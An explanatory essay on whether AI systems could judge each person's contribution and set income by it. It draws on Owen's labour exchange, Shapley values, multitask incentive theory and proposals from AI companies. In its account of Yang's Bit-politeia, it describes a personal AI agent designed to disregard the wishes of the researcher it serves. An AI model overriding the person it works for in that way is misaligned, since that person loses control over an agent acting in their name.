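# Paying People by AI-Judged Contribution: Evidence from Labour Notes, Work Points, Soviet Plans and Kibbutzim

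## The proposal to let AI judge contribution and allocate goods by it

Some writers on the economics of artificial intelligence have suggested that AI systems could assess how much each person adds to the lives of others, and that this assessment, instead of the market, could determine people's income or share of goods. Related schemes have been tried before. Nineteenth-century reformers opened shops where certificates of hours worked served as money. Chinese collective farms credited members with points for their labour and divided part of the farm's income by them. Soviet ministries paid factory managers for meeting plan targets, and Israeli kibbutzim for decades gave members the same income whatever work they did. Nobody has yet run an economy on AI judgements, so most of the evidence on whether this could work comes from these schemes and some recent experiments on AI models.

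Suppose a man nurses his mother through dementia and also maintains a free software library that several hospitals use. His *contribution* is what his activity adds for other people, here his mother's comfort and the hospitals' working software. Its *social value* is the worth to society that an assessor assigns to it, as distinct from its market price, which is zero for both activities. No assessor observes the whole contribution, so a system records an *indicator*, an observable quantity such as hours at the bedside or downloads of the library. *Gaming* means raising one's score without raising the contribution it should track, for example by splitting one software fix into ten. An *AI judge* is an AI system that scores or ranks people, work or projects, where the score affects what they receive. A model that only comments on the man's code is not an AI judge. *Legitimacy* is acceptance,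 among the people assessed, that the assessor has the right to decide, even when the decision goes against them. Accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for legitimacy, since people can accept a lottery and reject an accurate score.

Gaming is one reason that an indicator becomes less reliable once someone uses it to control behaviour, a pattern known, in its broad modern form, as Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote in 1975 that statistical relations that had looked steady in past data broke down when the British authorities relied on them to steer the economy through the money supply. The standard modern example is academic life. Yang (2026), in *Bit-politeia*, a design for an AI-run research community, blames falsified data and "paper mills", businesses that sell fabricated articles, on the weight that universities give to publication counts,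 journal rankings and citations. An AI judge's score is also an indicator. It may rest on far more evidence than a count of articles, but people whose income depends on it will still learn how to raise it.

### Why anyone would look past wages

A wage depends on what a buyer will pay and on how many other people could do the job, but not necessarily on the benefit to everyone else. Care inside a family has no buyer. People can use a published theorem or a free software library without paying, so most of its value never reaches the person who made it. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States had kept only about 2 per cent of the social value of their innovations. Yang complains that no mature algorithm can price contributions that nobody buys, and considers this one of the main technical obstacles to a fairer system of distribution.

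The complaint that care and research are underpaid is reasonable, but it depends on an estimate of what they are worth. The usual estimates rely on market prices, such as what a hired carer would cost or what firms would spend to rewrite the software. An AI judge that used the same method would extend the market's valuations to unpaid work. Otherwise, somebody would have to choose another basis for its valuations.

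A second reason for interest in the idea is uncertainty about the future of wages. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that while AI is better at only 90 per cent of a job, the remaining 10 per cent makes human workers more productive and expands to keep nearly everyone employed. Even an AI that could do the whole job might leave room for people if it were expensive to run at some tasks or needed different inputs. Amodei expects both protections to fail in the long run, when AI becomes broadly effective and very cheap. In a study of taxation, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) describe a stage in which autonomous AI systems produce most economic value and absorb a growing share of resources. Taxes on labour income, on which governments now rely heavily, could then stop mattering.

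If wages no longer distribute most of what an economy produces, something else must, such as equal shares, ownership or somebody's judgement of what people deserve. But the two reasons for wanting an AI judge are hard to reconcile. Today, rewarding nursing or open-source work better might draw more people into it, so the judge would serve an economic purpose. In the long-run economy that Amodei describes, output hardly depends on human effort. A judge there would be deciding which human activities deserve encouragement for their own sake, and nobody could use production figures to show that it was wrong.

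### Proposals to pay by judged contribution

Amodei raises the possibility in one sentence, as one of several. Amodei suspects that a large universal basic income would be only a small part of a solution, then suggests a capitalist economy of AI systems that give out resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans", a judgement that would derive ultimately from human values. Amodei also refers jokingly to Whuffie, the reputation currency in a Cory Doctorow novel, and adds that people might remain economically valuable after all. Amodei grants that every option has many possible problems and that it would take long experiment to find out whether any of them makes sense. The head of a leading AI company thus thought the arrangement worth mentioning, though it would be unfair to read the passage as a plan.

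Yang's paper, from January 2026, sets out a plan, but only for research. A researcher joins Bit-politeia as a "resident" and must act through a personal AI agent. The agent learns the resident's expertise, opinions and connections from daily conversation, but its instructions put scientific progress first, the prosperity of the community second and the resident's own interests third. It can therefore disregard what the resident wants, and Yang calls it the resident's "AI Superego". The agents are organized in groups of three to 25, in a hierarchy of ten levels. Each group elects one to three core members, who also join a group on the level above.

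Payment starts when an agent proposes a reward for a resident's research. The other agents in the group assess the work and each propose a sum. The assessments and sums pass up the hierarchy, level by level, and the top group sets the final amount. The community issues that amount in a new virtual currency, the Stater, and records the decision on a blockchain, a shared record designed so that no member can secretly alter it. Since the Stater is worth only what members will trade for it, generous awards would cause inflation. Yang suggests using classic results from each discipline as benchmarks for pricing, and adds that the first benchmark rewards could go to the design of Bit-politeia itself.

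The organising principle is democratic centralism, the communist party rule that lower bodies elect higher ones and then follow their decisions. An upper group must confirm the elections below it, and can send back an assessment or order a new election if it gives reasons. Yang warns that some fields have little text for a model to learn from, or text that leans to one side. A fabricated discovery may also earn its reward long before anyone tries to replicate it, so Yang would freeze some rewards until replication and punish fraud severely. To guard against corruption, Yang relies on open records and on the fact that dishonest agents would have to win more than half the seats in various groups.

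That last safeguard seems weaker than it sounds, because Yang also wants the 25 agents to share an open base model and public prompts so that they behave consistently. Their judgments would therefore not be independent, and a paper written to impress one agent may well impress the rest. Yang reports no trial, although the paper claims that the mechanism could extend to resource allocation throughout society. Deep Funding, for example, has gone further in practice by using competing models to help divide money among open-source projects.

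In 1996 the British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a version with human administrators, called a participation income. It would be a flat payment to everyone who takes part in society in some recognised way. Paid work would qualify, and so would approved education or training, care for children or for elderly or disabled dependants, approved voluntary work, and unemployment while available for work. People past pension age or unable to work through illness or disability would also qualify. Atkinson was sympathetic to an unconditional income but doubted that voters would support one, so he added the condition to win their support. His assessors would have a much easier task than an AI judge, because they would decide only whether someone falls into a category and would never have to rank a week of nursing a parent against a week of teaching. Someone would still have to decide which voluntary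 work to approve.

### What AI companies advocate instead

The people who run AI companies mostly ask for payments that don't require judging anyone's contribution. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) sorts the main proposals for sharing wealth after artificial general intelligence (AI able to do essentially all human work) into four kinds, none of which takes account of what a citizen has contributed. The state can pay everyone cash (a universal basic income), provide free services that cover all basic needs, give people shares or other capital of their own, or hold the capital in a sovereign wealth fund and distribute the dividends. The proposals differ mainly in how much control citizens get over the capital.

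Elon Musk wants a "universal high income" paid in federal cheques. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was once enthusiastic about basic income but now prefers "an ownership share in whatever the AI creates", according to *On UBI, UBW, and UEW* (Rajan, 2026). *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) reports that by May 2026 Altman thought fixed cash payments were insufficient on their own and favoured public wealth funds or "universal basic compute". The Berggruen Institute explains that universal basic compute would give everyone a portion of a powerful AI system to use, sell or donate.

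OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI, and calls the company's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, quotes the plan and recalls Altman's earlier idea that companies above a certain valuation should put 2.5 per cent of their market value into such a fund each year, in shares. *Economic Policy for AGI*, from Google DeepMind, compares 24 labour, welfare and tax measures and recommends a negative income tax, under which people with low earnings receive money from the tax office instead of paying tax.

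Amodei's more recent *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) considers what to do if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour. It names universal basic income, funded by taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains, and universal capital accounts, but not AI systems that decide whom to reward. Anthropic's company page of the same title reserves basic income, sovereign wealth models and equity sharing for a world of unprecedented unemployment, a scenario in which the company says it is less sure of the answers.

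One detail in the full framework comes closer to Atkinson. Anthropic (2026) proposes that, at around 10 per cent unemployment, the government make monthly payments to displaced workers who have run out of unemployment insurance and to new entrants who cannot find a job. Those who opt into roles with labour shortages, such as health care, education, and child and elder care, would receive more. The government would therefore pay extra for useful work, but based on the category of work rather than a score for each individual.

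Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle for profitability. Such motives would not determine whether a fund would be good for the public.

An unconditional income would also give carers money without measuring their care. Mureithi (2026), in *AI, the Future of Work*, argues that it could support unpaid care and community work by giving people security whether or not they have a job. The man with the software library would be paid, and so would a neighbour who does nothing for anyone. Pretending to care for a parent would not raise anyone's payment, but neither would actually caring for one.

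Trammell and Ho discuss a worry that basic income is fragile, because the state must keep paying people whose labour has lost its value and who can therefore no longer press their demands by striking. They answer that rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people whose labour has little market value. Having an AI judge contribution would not remove the worry, because recipients would still depend on someone's willingness to pay and would also need the AI to judge them favourably.

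### The case for an AI judge

The case for an AI judge is mainly that it could do what earlier assessors lacked the time or money to do. A farm bookkeeper could count the days a member worked but had no time to establish what the member achieved each day, so the farm used the count as a substitute. A language model could read the software library, the bug reports and the hospitals' accounts of using it, and could take into account that the maintainer was up half the night with his mother. It could do this for millions of people at a lower cost per case than any human panel, and it could apply the same instructions to a stranger as to the foreman's cousin.

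Amodei makes a similar argument about law. Biased humans have always had to interpret rules such as the ban on "cruel and unusual punishment", and he argues that AI is the first technology that can make "broad, fuzzy judgements in a repeatable and mechanical way". Researchers could also study how a model was trained and inspect it for hidden bias, which they cannot do with a human judge. Amodei suggests that AI assist judges rather than replace them.

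The argument is somewhat weaker for pay than for law. A court has a statute or precedent to interpret, however vague. But no statute sets how many hours of bedside care equal a software library, and judging consistently does not settle the question. A flaw in a national AI judge would also affect everyone it scored, whereas a foreman's prejudice affects only the workers on his farm.

*All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, raises an objection about legitimacy that could hold even if a model judged every case correctly. It responds to Amodei's sentence by likening the AI systems in it to parents who provide for their human children and decide how to reward or punish them, an arrangement "rather close to a benevolent dictator". Its author, who works on AI safety, accepts that AI will become far more intelligent than people but denies that people must therefore accept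 its rule, and writes that a model's good character is "never a substitute for our democratic process".

Whether a clerk, a committee or a model keeps the score, four questions bring out how such a system treats the people in it.

1. What does the system record? Whatever contribution the record misses goes unrewarded, and whatever a person can add to the record without contributing invites gaming.
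2. Who judges? In Bit-politeia the agents vote, but whoever selects the language model and writes its prompts has shaped every vote beforehand.
3. What depends on the score? A prize on top of a salary gives people some reason to game it. A score that decides whether a family eats gives them a much stronger one, and makes an honest error far more costly.
4. Who can appeal or leave? Yang provides no way for a researcher to contest the top group's figure, though the researcher could walk out and keep a university salary. In an economy where AI systems handed out most resources, a person with a low score might have no other income to fall back on.

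## Theory: dividing joint results and paying by a score

A hospital ward, a film crew or a laboratory produces one result from many people's work, so paying its members by contribution means deciding how much of that result to credit to each. Even if a judge solved this problem of *attribution*, people would change how they work once they knew what raised their pay. Economists have studied both problems for more than fifty years, mostly with managers and foremen in mind, and many of their results hold whoever does the measuring.

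### Team production

The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz gave the standard example in 1972. Two men lift heavy cargo into a truck. Their employer can weigh what they load in a day but cannot tell from the weight how much of the lifting each man did. Alchian and Demsetz called this *team production*, meaning that the output is more than a sum of the workers' separate outputs. If x and y are the men's efforts and the load is 2x + 3y, an employer who could observe the efforts could calculate each man's part of the load. If the load is x times y, it has no such separate parts, because there would be no load if either man made no effort.

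People who share a team's income are tempted to slack. Suppose three partners split their income equally, and one of them could add $30 to it by working an extra hour. For the group, the hour is worth working if he would accept less than $30 for the tiredness and lost leisure. But his share is only $10, so he works the hour only if he would accept less than $10. The economist Bengt Holmstrom proved in 1982 that, in general, no rule for dividing the whole income solves this problem if the partners can observe only the total.

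Alchian and Demsetz's remedy was a monitor who watches the others work, sets their pay, and hires and dismisses them. To stop the monitor from slacking too, they would let him keep whatever is left after paying everyone else. They thought dock workers were easier to monitor than lawyers, because a dock worker's movements show roughly what he is achieving, while an observer can learn little by watching a lawyer think.

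An AI judge might be a very good monitor. It could read every draft and message a legal team produced. If it could tell from them how much each lawyer had done, pay could depend directly on that, and Holmstrom's result would no longer apply. But the officials who ran such a judge for a whole country would not be paid out of the surplus, so careless scoring would have little effect on their income.

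### The Shapley value

Even if we could observe everyone's work perfectly, we would still have to decide how to divide what they produce together. Suppose three people run an online service. A writes the program, B runs the servers and C writes the manual. A and B together produce something worth 90, and all three together produce something worth 120. Any other combination, or any one of them alone, produces nothing. Suppose also that everyone agrees on these figures.

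Paying each person what the group would lose without them can add up to more than the group produces. If A left, the other two would produce nothing, so A's marginal contribution is 120. B's is also 120, and C's is 30. These sum to 270, but the group has only 120 to share. This problem doesn't arise in textbook markets where doubling every input exactly doubles the output, because paying each small unit of input what the last unit added then uses up the output exactly. A group of three people who need one another is far from that case.

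The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution in 1953. In his method, the three join the group one at a time, and each gets credit for whatever they add on arrival. That credit depends on the order in which they join, so the method averages it over all six possible orders.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 90 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 120 | 0 |
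| B, A, C | 90 | 0 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 55 | 55 | 10 |

The averages, 55, 55 and 10, add up to 120. Shapley proved that his method is the only one that always meets four conditions:

1. The members receive the whole product.
2. Two people who would add the same amount to any group receive the same.
3. Someone who adds nothing to any group receives nothing.
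4. If the members run two separate projects, each person's pay is the sum of what they would get for each project on its own.

Under these axioms, the 120 in the example can be split into two projects, one worth 90 that needs only A and B, and one worth 30 that needs all three. C adds nothing to the first project, and A and B are interchangeable in it, so A and B get 45 each. All three are interchangeable in the second, so they get 10 each.

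The four conditions express a view of what is fair, so nobody could discover them by watching A, B and C more closely. A traditional kibbutz would have rejected the third condition and paid everyone 40. People who think pay should follow effort would reject the second, since two people can add the same amount with very different effort. The fourth has had critics since the 1950s, though the economist Peyton Young showed in 1985 that a more appealing rule can replace both it and the third: if circumstances change so that a person adds at least as much as before to every group, that person's pay should not fall. The division is still 55, 55 and 10. These results therefore support using the Shapley value only in a community that agrees with the conditions.

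The answer also depends on what counts as one contributor. If A and B register as a single firm, the firm keeps its 90 and splits the extra 30 evenly with C, who now gets 15. If instead A opens a second account and divides the program between the two, so that the service needs both, there are four members. A's two accounts then receive 75 in total, B gets 37.5 and C gets 7.5. A has gained 20 without contributing anything more. An AI judge could perhaps detect the second account, but it would have more trouble deciding whether a research department of 40 people is one contributor or 40.

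Shapley's method requires a figure for what every possible group would have produced. Three people can form seven groups, but thirty can form more than a billion, almost none of which ever worked together, so somebody has to estimate their output. A well-informed AI could estimate figures such as the 90 and the 120 much better than a committee could, but the community would still have to choose whether A should get 55 or 40.

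### Who found the enzyme?

A scientific dispute in the autumn of 2026 shows how hard it can be to establish even the figures. On 23 September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credited the company's AI model with an autonomous discovery, made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 copies of Claude had searched DNA data for 21 hours and picked out an enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. Biologists already knew the enzyme. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Anthropic considered two things new: a partner protein and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats next to the enzyme's gene. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system from which biologists developed a gene-editing tool.

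Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his team had made the discovery first but had not yet published it. The team had also been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. In Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mestre told CNN that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as his team's. He does not allege deliberate copying, but thinks it more likely that people and earlier knowledge guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts, that its biologists cannot access them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

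If a judge had to divide a prize of 100 between the two groups, and each had found the system independently, each group's marginal contribution would be zero, because the other could have produced the finding alone. (In the example of the online service, the marginal contributions added up to more than twice the product.) The Shapley value would give each group 50, while scientific custom would give most of the credit to whoever published first. If Claude had needed the Copenhagen files, which Anthropic's reply rules out, Anthropic would have added nothing that Copenhagen could not produce by itself, and the Shapley value would give Copenhagen all 100.

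The division therefore depends on facts that outsiders cannot currently check. The Copenhagen work is unpublished, and only Anthropic knows in detail what went into training its model. Even the dates are unclear. Martínez Ron (2026), in *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado*, reports Mestre's claim that he described the system in 2022. In the New York Times's account, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) summarises, he first came across the enzymes that year and had known about the repeats for "more than one year". An AI judge that had read every published paper could not check these facts either, and if the judge were a Claude model, it would have been built by Anthropic, one of the parties.

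Anthropic's own share would need dividing too. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the technical report, the search ran without human intervention, but in a later phase the scientists directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code. Recul quotes Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, who considers such systems "really good at grunt work when orchestrated by experts" and points out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. Somebody also had to decide that this kind of enzyme was worth searching for.

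No one knows what the system does in the virus, either. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, reports one biologist's view that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that working out its function is the real discovery. If the function is dull, there will be little to divide. If it leads to a better gene editor, whoever works out the function will have a strong claim to the reward, and a judge who had paid it all out in 2026 would have paid the wrong people.

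### Merit and value to others

Mestre says that his team had studied these enzymes for four years and that Claude needed less than a day. Some people would want to reward the four years for their own sake. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued against doing so in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960). In chapter 6, he distinguishes the value of a person's activity to others from the person's merit, meaning what makes the conduct praiseworthy, such as effort or sacrifice. A singer born with a fine voice may give great pleasure with little merit. Someone who practises for years but still sings badly has merit, even though the singing pleases no one. Hayek thought that pay in a free society should depend on value, and that it neither could nor should depend on merit.

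One of his reasons was that a judge of merit has to know how much of a success came from a person's exertion and how much from talent, upbringing or luck, and nobody knows this about other people. Another was that merit is a poor thing to encourage, because when two people can do the same job, everyone is better off if the one who finds it easy does it. Hayek applied this to exploration and research, where few of the people who search succeed. Paying everyone who had searched honestly would do little to attract the best searchers, and somebody would need the power to decide who could search at others' expense. He also thought that a low income would be harder to bear in a society that treated income as proof of merit. A low official contribution score might be hard to bear for much the same reason.

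In Hayek's account, the people who receive a service determine its value through what they are willing to give for it. An AI judge of contribution would also assess what an activity adds for others instead of how hard it was, but if it assigned a social value to the hospitals' free software, it would replace the recipients' valuation with its own. Hayek also objected to this kind of valuation because it depends on knowledge that no central office can collect.

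In *Principles of Social Justice* (1999), the British political philosopher David Miller argues that people can deserve rewards for their performance, and that economic performance consists in producing things that others value. On this view, a sprinter who finishes first deserves the medal even if she was born with good lungs and the runner behind her trained harder. Unchosen talent does not cancel desert, although a pure fluke does. Hayek's case against rewarding merit mostly does not apply to this position, because it was aimed at moral effort, which Miller's kind of desert does not require.

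Miller thus gives supporters of an AI judge a moral reason to pay by contribution. They would need one in Amodei's long-run economy, where pay no longer has to draw people into useful work. But Miller's view requires that the performance be the person's own. For a joint product, it leaves the manual writer's claim as uncertain as before, since 10 and 15 are both defensible rewards for the manual.

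### Two tasks and one score

Attribution would matter less if a score only had to motivate people, since an employer can pay a useful bonus without knowing anyone's exact share. But firms use bonuses surprisingly little. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why so many employment contracts specify a fixed wage. The usual explanation was that when the measure of a worker's output is noisy, a bonus makes the worker's income vary by chance, and the employer has to pay extra to compensate. Their model adds that most jobs consist of several tasks, some much easier to measure than others. Paying for the measurable tasks draws effort away from the rest, which economists call the *multitask problem*. This problem can make a fixed wage the best choice even when, in Holmstrom and Milgrom's words, "good, objective output measures are available".

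In the model, the worker decides how much effort to put into each task. The employer sees a noisy signal of that effort and pays a fixed sum plus a rate per unit of signal. Where the employer can measure task 1 but has no measure of task 2, the best rate for task 1 is

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on tasks 1 and 2. The C terms describe how the worker's burden grows with effort, and C₁₂ measures how much effort on one task adds to the difficulty of the other. Each extra unit of effort on task 1 therefore displaces C₁₂/C₂₂ units on task 2, and the numerator subtracts their value. The worker's dislike of risk, r, and the noise in the measure, σ², appear only in the denominator. A more precise measure of task 1 therefore justifies a higher rate if the numerator is positive. If the numerator is negative,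 because the displaced work is worth more than the measured work, no bonus is worth paying, however precise the measure.

A simpler example, without noise, shows what a better judge could achieve. Suppose a teacher spends time m preparing pupils for a test and time u on the pupils' own questions. The social value of the teaching is m times u, so either activity is worthless without the other. The judge's score is m + ku, where k is the fraction of u that the judge detects. A judge that looks only at test results has a k of 0, while one that listens to every lesson might have a k of 0.9.

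The teacher has ten hours to split. An hour of test preparation adds 1 to the score and an hour on questions adds k. If k is below 1, a teacher who wants the highest score spends all ten hours on test preparation, and the value is 10 times 0, which is zero, even if k is 0.99. If k is exactly 1, the teacher doesn't care how the hours are split. If k is above 1, all ten hours go to questions and the value is again zero. A fixed salary gives the teacher no financial reason to favour either task. If a salaried teacher is willing to work the ten hours and the school asks for them to be divided evenly, the value is 25.

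The outcome is quite different if the two activities do not compete. Suppose that m takes m²/2 in effort and u takes u²/2, whatever the amount of the other, and that pay is b per point. The worker then chooses m to maximise bm − m²/2, which gives m = b, and chooses u to maximise bku − u²/2, which gives u = bk. The value is m times u, or kb², so every improvement in k now raises it. The table compares the two cases, with b set at 5 so that a perfect measure would also produce 25.

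| k | Value when ten hours are split | Value when each task has its own cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 12.5 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 22.5 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 24.75 |

Between these extremes, the tasks compete to some degree. We can represent this by adding a term cmu to the cost of effort, where c runs from 0 (no competition) towards 1 (each hour spent on one task is an hour lost to the other). The worker then puts nothing into u until k exceeds c. If c is 0.6, for example, raising k from 0.1 to 0.5 achieves nothing. A modest improvement in measurement may therefore have no visible effect, and people could wrongly conclude that measurement does not matter.

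Work in fixed shifts resembles the first case. A nurse who is talking with a frightened patient is not filling in charts, and a home carer with 15 minutes per visit can either finish the listed tasks or have a conversation. The second case fits work whose tasks come at different times or use different abilities. A farmer harvests in summer and clears ditches in winter, and a lorry driver who has reached the legal limit on driving hours can still look after the vehicle. Most jobs are somewhere in between. But a judge that scored everything people do for one another, including care and friendship, would probably move many people closer to the first case, because all these activities compete for the same waking hours.

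In the model, everything that counts towards the score is assumed to be useful. But if an hour of gaming the score earns more than an hour of test preparation, the teacher will spend all ten hours gaming it. This is one way Goodhart's law can arise. The judge would then need to recognise and discount the gaming as well as notice more of the useful work.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also considered dividing the work differently, so that one person does the easily measured tasks for a strong bonus and somebody else does the other tasks for a salary. That works in a warehouse, but it would be awkward in a classroom, where the same teacher has to do both, and more awkward in a family.

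### Where paying by output works

Some jobs come close to having a single task. In 1994 and 1995 Safelite, a company that replaces broken car windscreens, moved its installers from hourly wages to pay per windscreen. The economist Edward Lazear studied the change using records on about 3,000 workers over 19 months, and published the results in 2000. Output per worker rose by 44 per cent. About half of the increase came from the same people working faster, and the rest mostly from the company attracting and keeping faster workers. Pay rose by about 10 per cent, so the firm and its installers both gained.

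Attribution was easy at Safelite because a single installer usually fitted each windscreen. Installers might have rushed and taken less care, but anyone whose work failed had to redo the job without extra pay and pay for the new glass. The score therefore included most of what a customer cares about. Installers also needed confidence that the rate would last, because workers learn to hold back when a firm cuts the rate after they speed up (the ratchet effect).

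Other employers have met the multitask problem much as the theory predicts. Fuhai Hong and colleagues published a field experiment in Chinese factories in 2018. Flat-wage workers who received a bonus for quantity produced considerably more, but quality fell sharply. Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer reported a similar experiment in Kenya in 2010, in which fifty of a hundred primary schools offered teachers prizes based on their pupils' test scores. Scores rose on the tests that counted for the prizes, and teachers held more test-preparation sessions. But they were absent as often as before and set no more homework, and the gains faded after the programme ended.

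An AI judge would probably have helped more in the factories than in the schools. An inspector or a camera can find a badly made part on the day it leaves the machine, and the employer can deduct it from the worker's bonus. A pupil's lasting learning becomes apparent years later, after many other teachers have contributed to it.

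## Case records: currencies based on hours of labour

Hours of work are much easier to measure than what a pupil will remember in ten years, and in the 1820s and 1830s several reformers tried to base a currency on them. They issued *labour notes*, which certified hours worked and could be exchanged for goods priced in hours. The best-known scheme was the National Equitable Labour Exchange, which Robert Owen, a cotton manufacturer turned social reformer, opened in Gray's Inn Road, London, on 17 September 1832.

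Frank Podmore's biography *Robert Owen* (1906) reprints an editorial from Owen's journal, *The Crisis*, that explains the reasoning for a currency based on hours of labour. According to the editorial, hundreds of thousands of tradesmen got up every morning without knowing where they would find work. Each could make more of his own product than he needed and wanted what the others made, but they had to trade through middlemen, who took a profit and sometimes had no money to buy with. If a shoemaker could swap shoes directly for a hat, with both valued in hours of labour, nobody would need the middleman.

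### How the exchange worked

A depositor brought finished goods to the exchange. The valuers priced the materials and the labour and divided the total by sixpence, which Owen took as the average hourly wage. The depositor received a labour note for that number of hours and could spend it on anything else in the building.

Suppose a shoemaker brings in a pair of shoes. The leather cost 2 shillings, and the valuers think an average workman would need ten hours to make them. A shilling was twelve pence, so ten hours at sixpence an hour come to 5 shillings. The total is 7 shillings, and the shoemaker gets a note for 14 hours, four of which cover the leather.

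The valuers used an average because some people take longer than others to make the same article. Owen had proposed counting the time of a workman of average skill and industry, according to *Labour for labour exchange in practice*, a history of such schemes in Britain and the United States. But the valuers also took account of what each trade earned outside. They in effect counted each sixpence of outside earnings as one hour, so a cabinet-maker who could get a shilling an hour elsewhere received two hours on his note for each hour of work. Dean (1996), in *Owenism, Co-operation, Socialism and Political Economy, 1817-1835*, points out that the notes were therefore never independent of the money prices that Owen wanted to escape.

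The exchange also took a commission, which Podmore puts at a penny in the shilling. That would be 7 pence on the shoes, or a little over an hour's work. George Jacob Holyoake, who knew many of Owen's followers, wrote in his *History of Co-operation* that Owen's own exchanges charged a halfpenny and some others about a penny.

So many people brought goods in the first week that they blocked the pavement, and the exchange had to close for three days to sort and price them. Many nearby shops advertised that they took the notes, and one of Owen's correspondents reported that the toll-keeper on Waterloo Bridge also accepted them. By 22 December, depositors had brought in goods valued at 445,501 hours, and customers had taken out 376,166 hours' worth.

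### The shoes and the hat

The formula took no account of whether anybody wanted the goods. If other shops sell shoes like these for 8 shillings, a dealer who has accepted a 14-hour note from a customer in place of 7 shillings can spend it on the shoes and resell them at a profit of a shilling. If the valuers also price a hat at 14 hours when shops sell the same hat for 4 shillings, nobody who knows this will give a 14-hour note for it, but many hatters will want to bring in more.

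If the exchange starts with 100 pairs of shoes and 100 hats, it has issued notes for 2,800 hours, ignoring commission. Once dealers have taken the shoes, notes for 1,400 hours are left, and their holders can spend them only on hats worth 4 shillings each. A one-hour note has fallen in value from 6 pence to about 3½ pence. A shoemaker who deposited another pair would give up shoes worth 8 shillings for a hat worth 4, so he stays away. This can happen even if the valuers measure everyone's hours perfectly.

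Holyoake describes a similar process. Shopkeepers deposited their unsellable stock at the exchange for labour notes, then used the notes to buy the best goods before the public arrived. Wholesale dealers disparaged the notes so that they could buy them cheaply and spend them on saleable goods. Holyoake writes that a businessman knew the exchange could not go on this way when he saw people deposit chimney ornaments and fire-screens and leave with kettles, good hats and sound bacon.

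Holyoake was writing several decades later and sometimes got dates wrong, but the surviving figures partly support him. At the Birmingham branch, people deposited 18,000 hours' worth of goods on the first day and took out only 900, and for some time afterwards withdrawals never exceeded half of deposits. A branch in Blackfriars Road, London, took in 32,759 hours' worth in its first five weeks and gave out 16,621. The main exchange held 69,335 hours' worth of stock, valued at about £1,733, by late December 1832. However, a new shop has to build up stock, and none of these accounts show which goods remained unsold.

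There is better evidence that food was scarce. In *The National Equitable Labour Exchange*, an article for the Co-operative Heritage Trust, Chapman Gibbs explains that most of Owen's followers were artisans, so the exchange had plenty of craft goods but too little food, which made the notes less useful. By the spring of 1834, customers had to pay three quarters of the price of groceries in cash.

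The stock shrank towards the end, from 54,852 hours in late January 1834 to 34,443 at the end of March. Deposits had fallen from over 10,000 hours a week in the autumn of 1833 to under 2,500 in February and March. But withdrawals in those two months exceeded deposits by only about 6,000 hours, so roughly 14,000 hours of stock disappeared in some other way. The exchange had delayed its accounts for a stocktaking and never published the result. It may have written off goods that nobody would take, or sold some of them for cash.

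### Disputes over valuation

In October 1832 a tailor complained in *The Times* that he had spent 36 shillings on cloth and trimmings for a coat and, after a three-day delay, received notes worth 32 shillings for the coat. Owen replied that the valuers had deliberately priced everything low so that the exchange could compete with other shops, and that the tailor's notes would therefore buy as much as ever. Podmore points out that the tailor would have done better to bring his 36 shillings to the exchange and not make the coat. A week later another tailor wrote that he had received the full market price for his labour on two misfits, a coat and a pair of trousers.

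A well-informed AI judge would probably avoid mistakes like these, since it could look up the price of cloth and compare the coat with thousands of others. It would have more trouble with the rule about average hours. George Mudie, who edited the gazette of some rival bazaars and had fallen out with Owen, complained that the exchange took the costs of middling manufacturers as its standard. Suppose a big workshop can make the shoes for 5 shillings, a middling one for 7, and a journeyman with few tools for 9. All three receive a 14-hour note, worth 7 shillings, so the big workshop gains 2 shillings and the journeyman loses 2. According to Dean, Owen did not deny that costs differed in this way, but answered that the journeyman could also buy cheaply at the exchange. Mudie also alleged that the valuers priced some goods at retail, some at wholesale, and some at the cost of the materials alone.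 He had a motive to criticise the exchange, but the two tailors' letters give his allegation some support.

Raw materials raised a similar difficulty. To price a coat purely in hours, the valuers would have needed to know how long the shepherd, the spinner and the weaver had worked on the cloth. *The Crisis* admitted that this was not easy to find out and used the market price "for the present".

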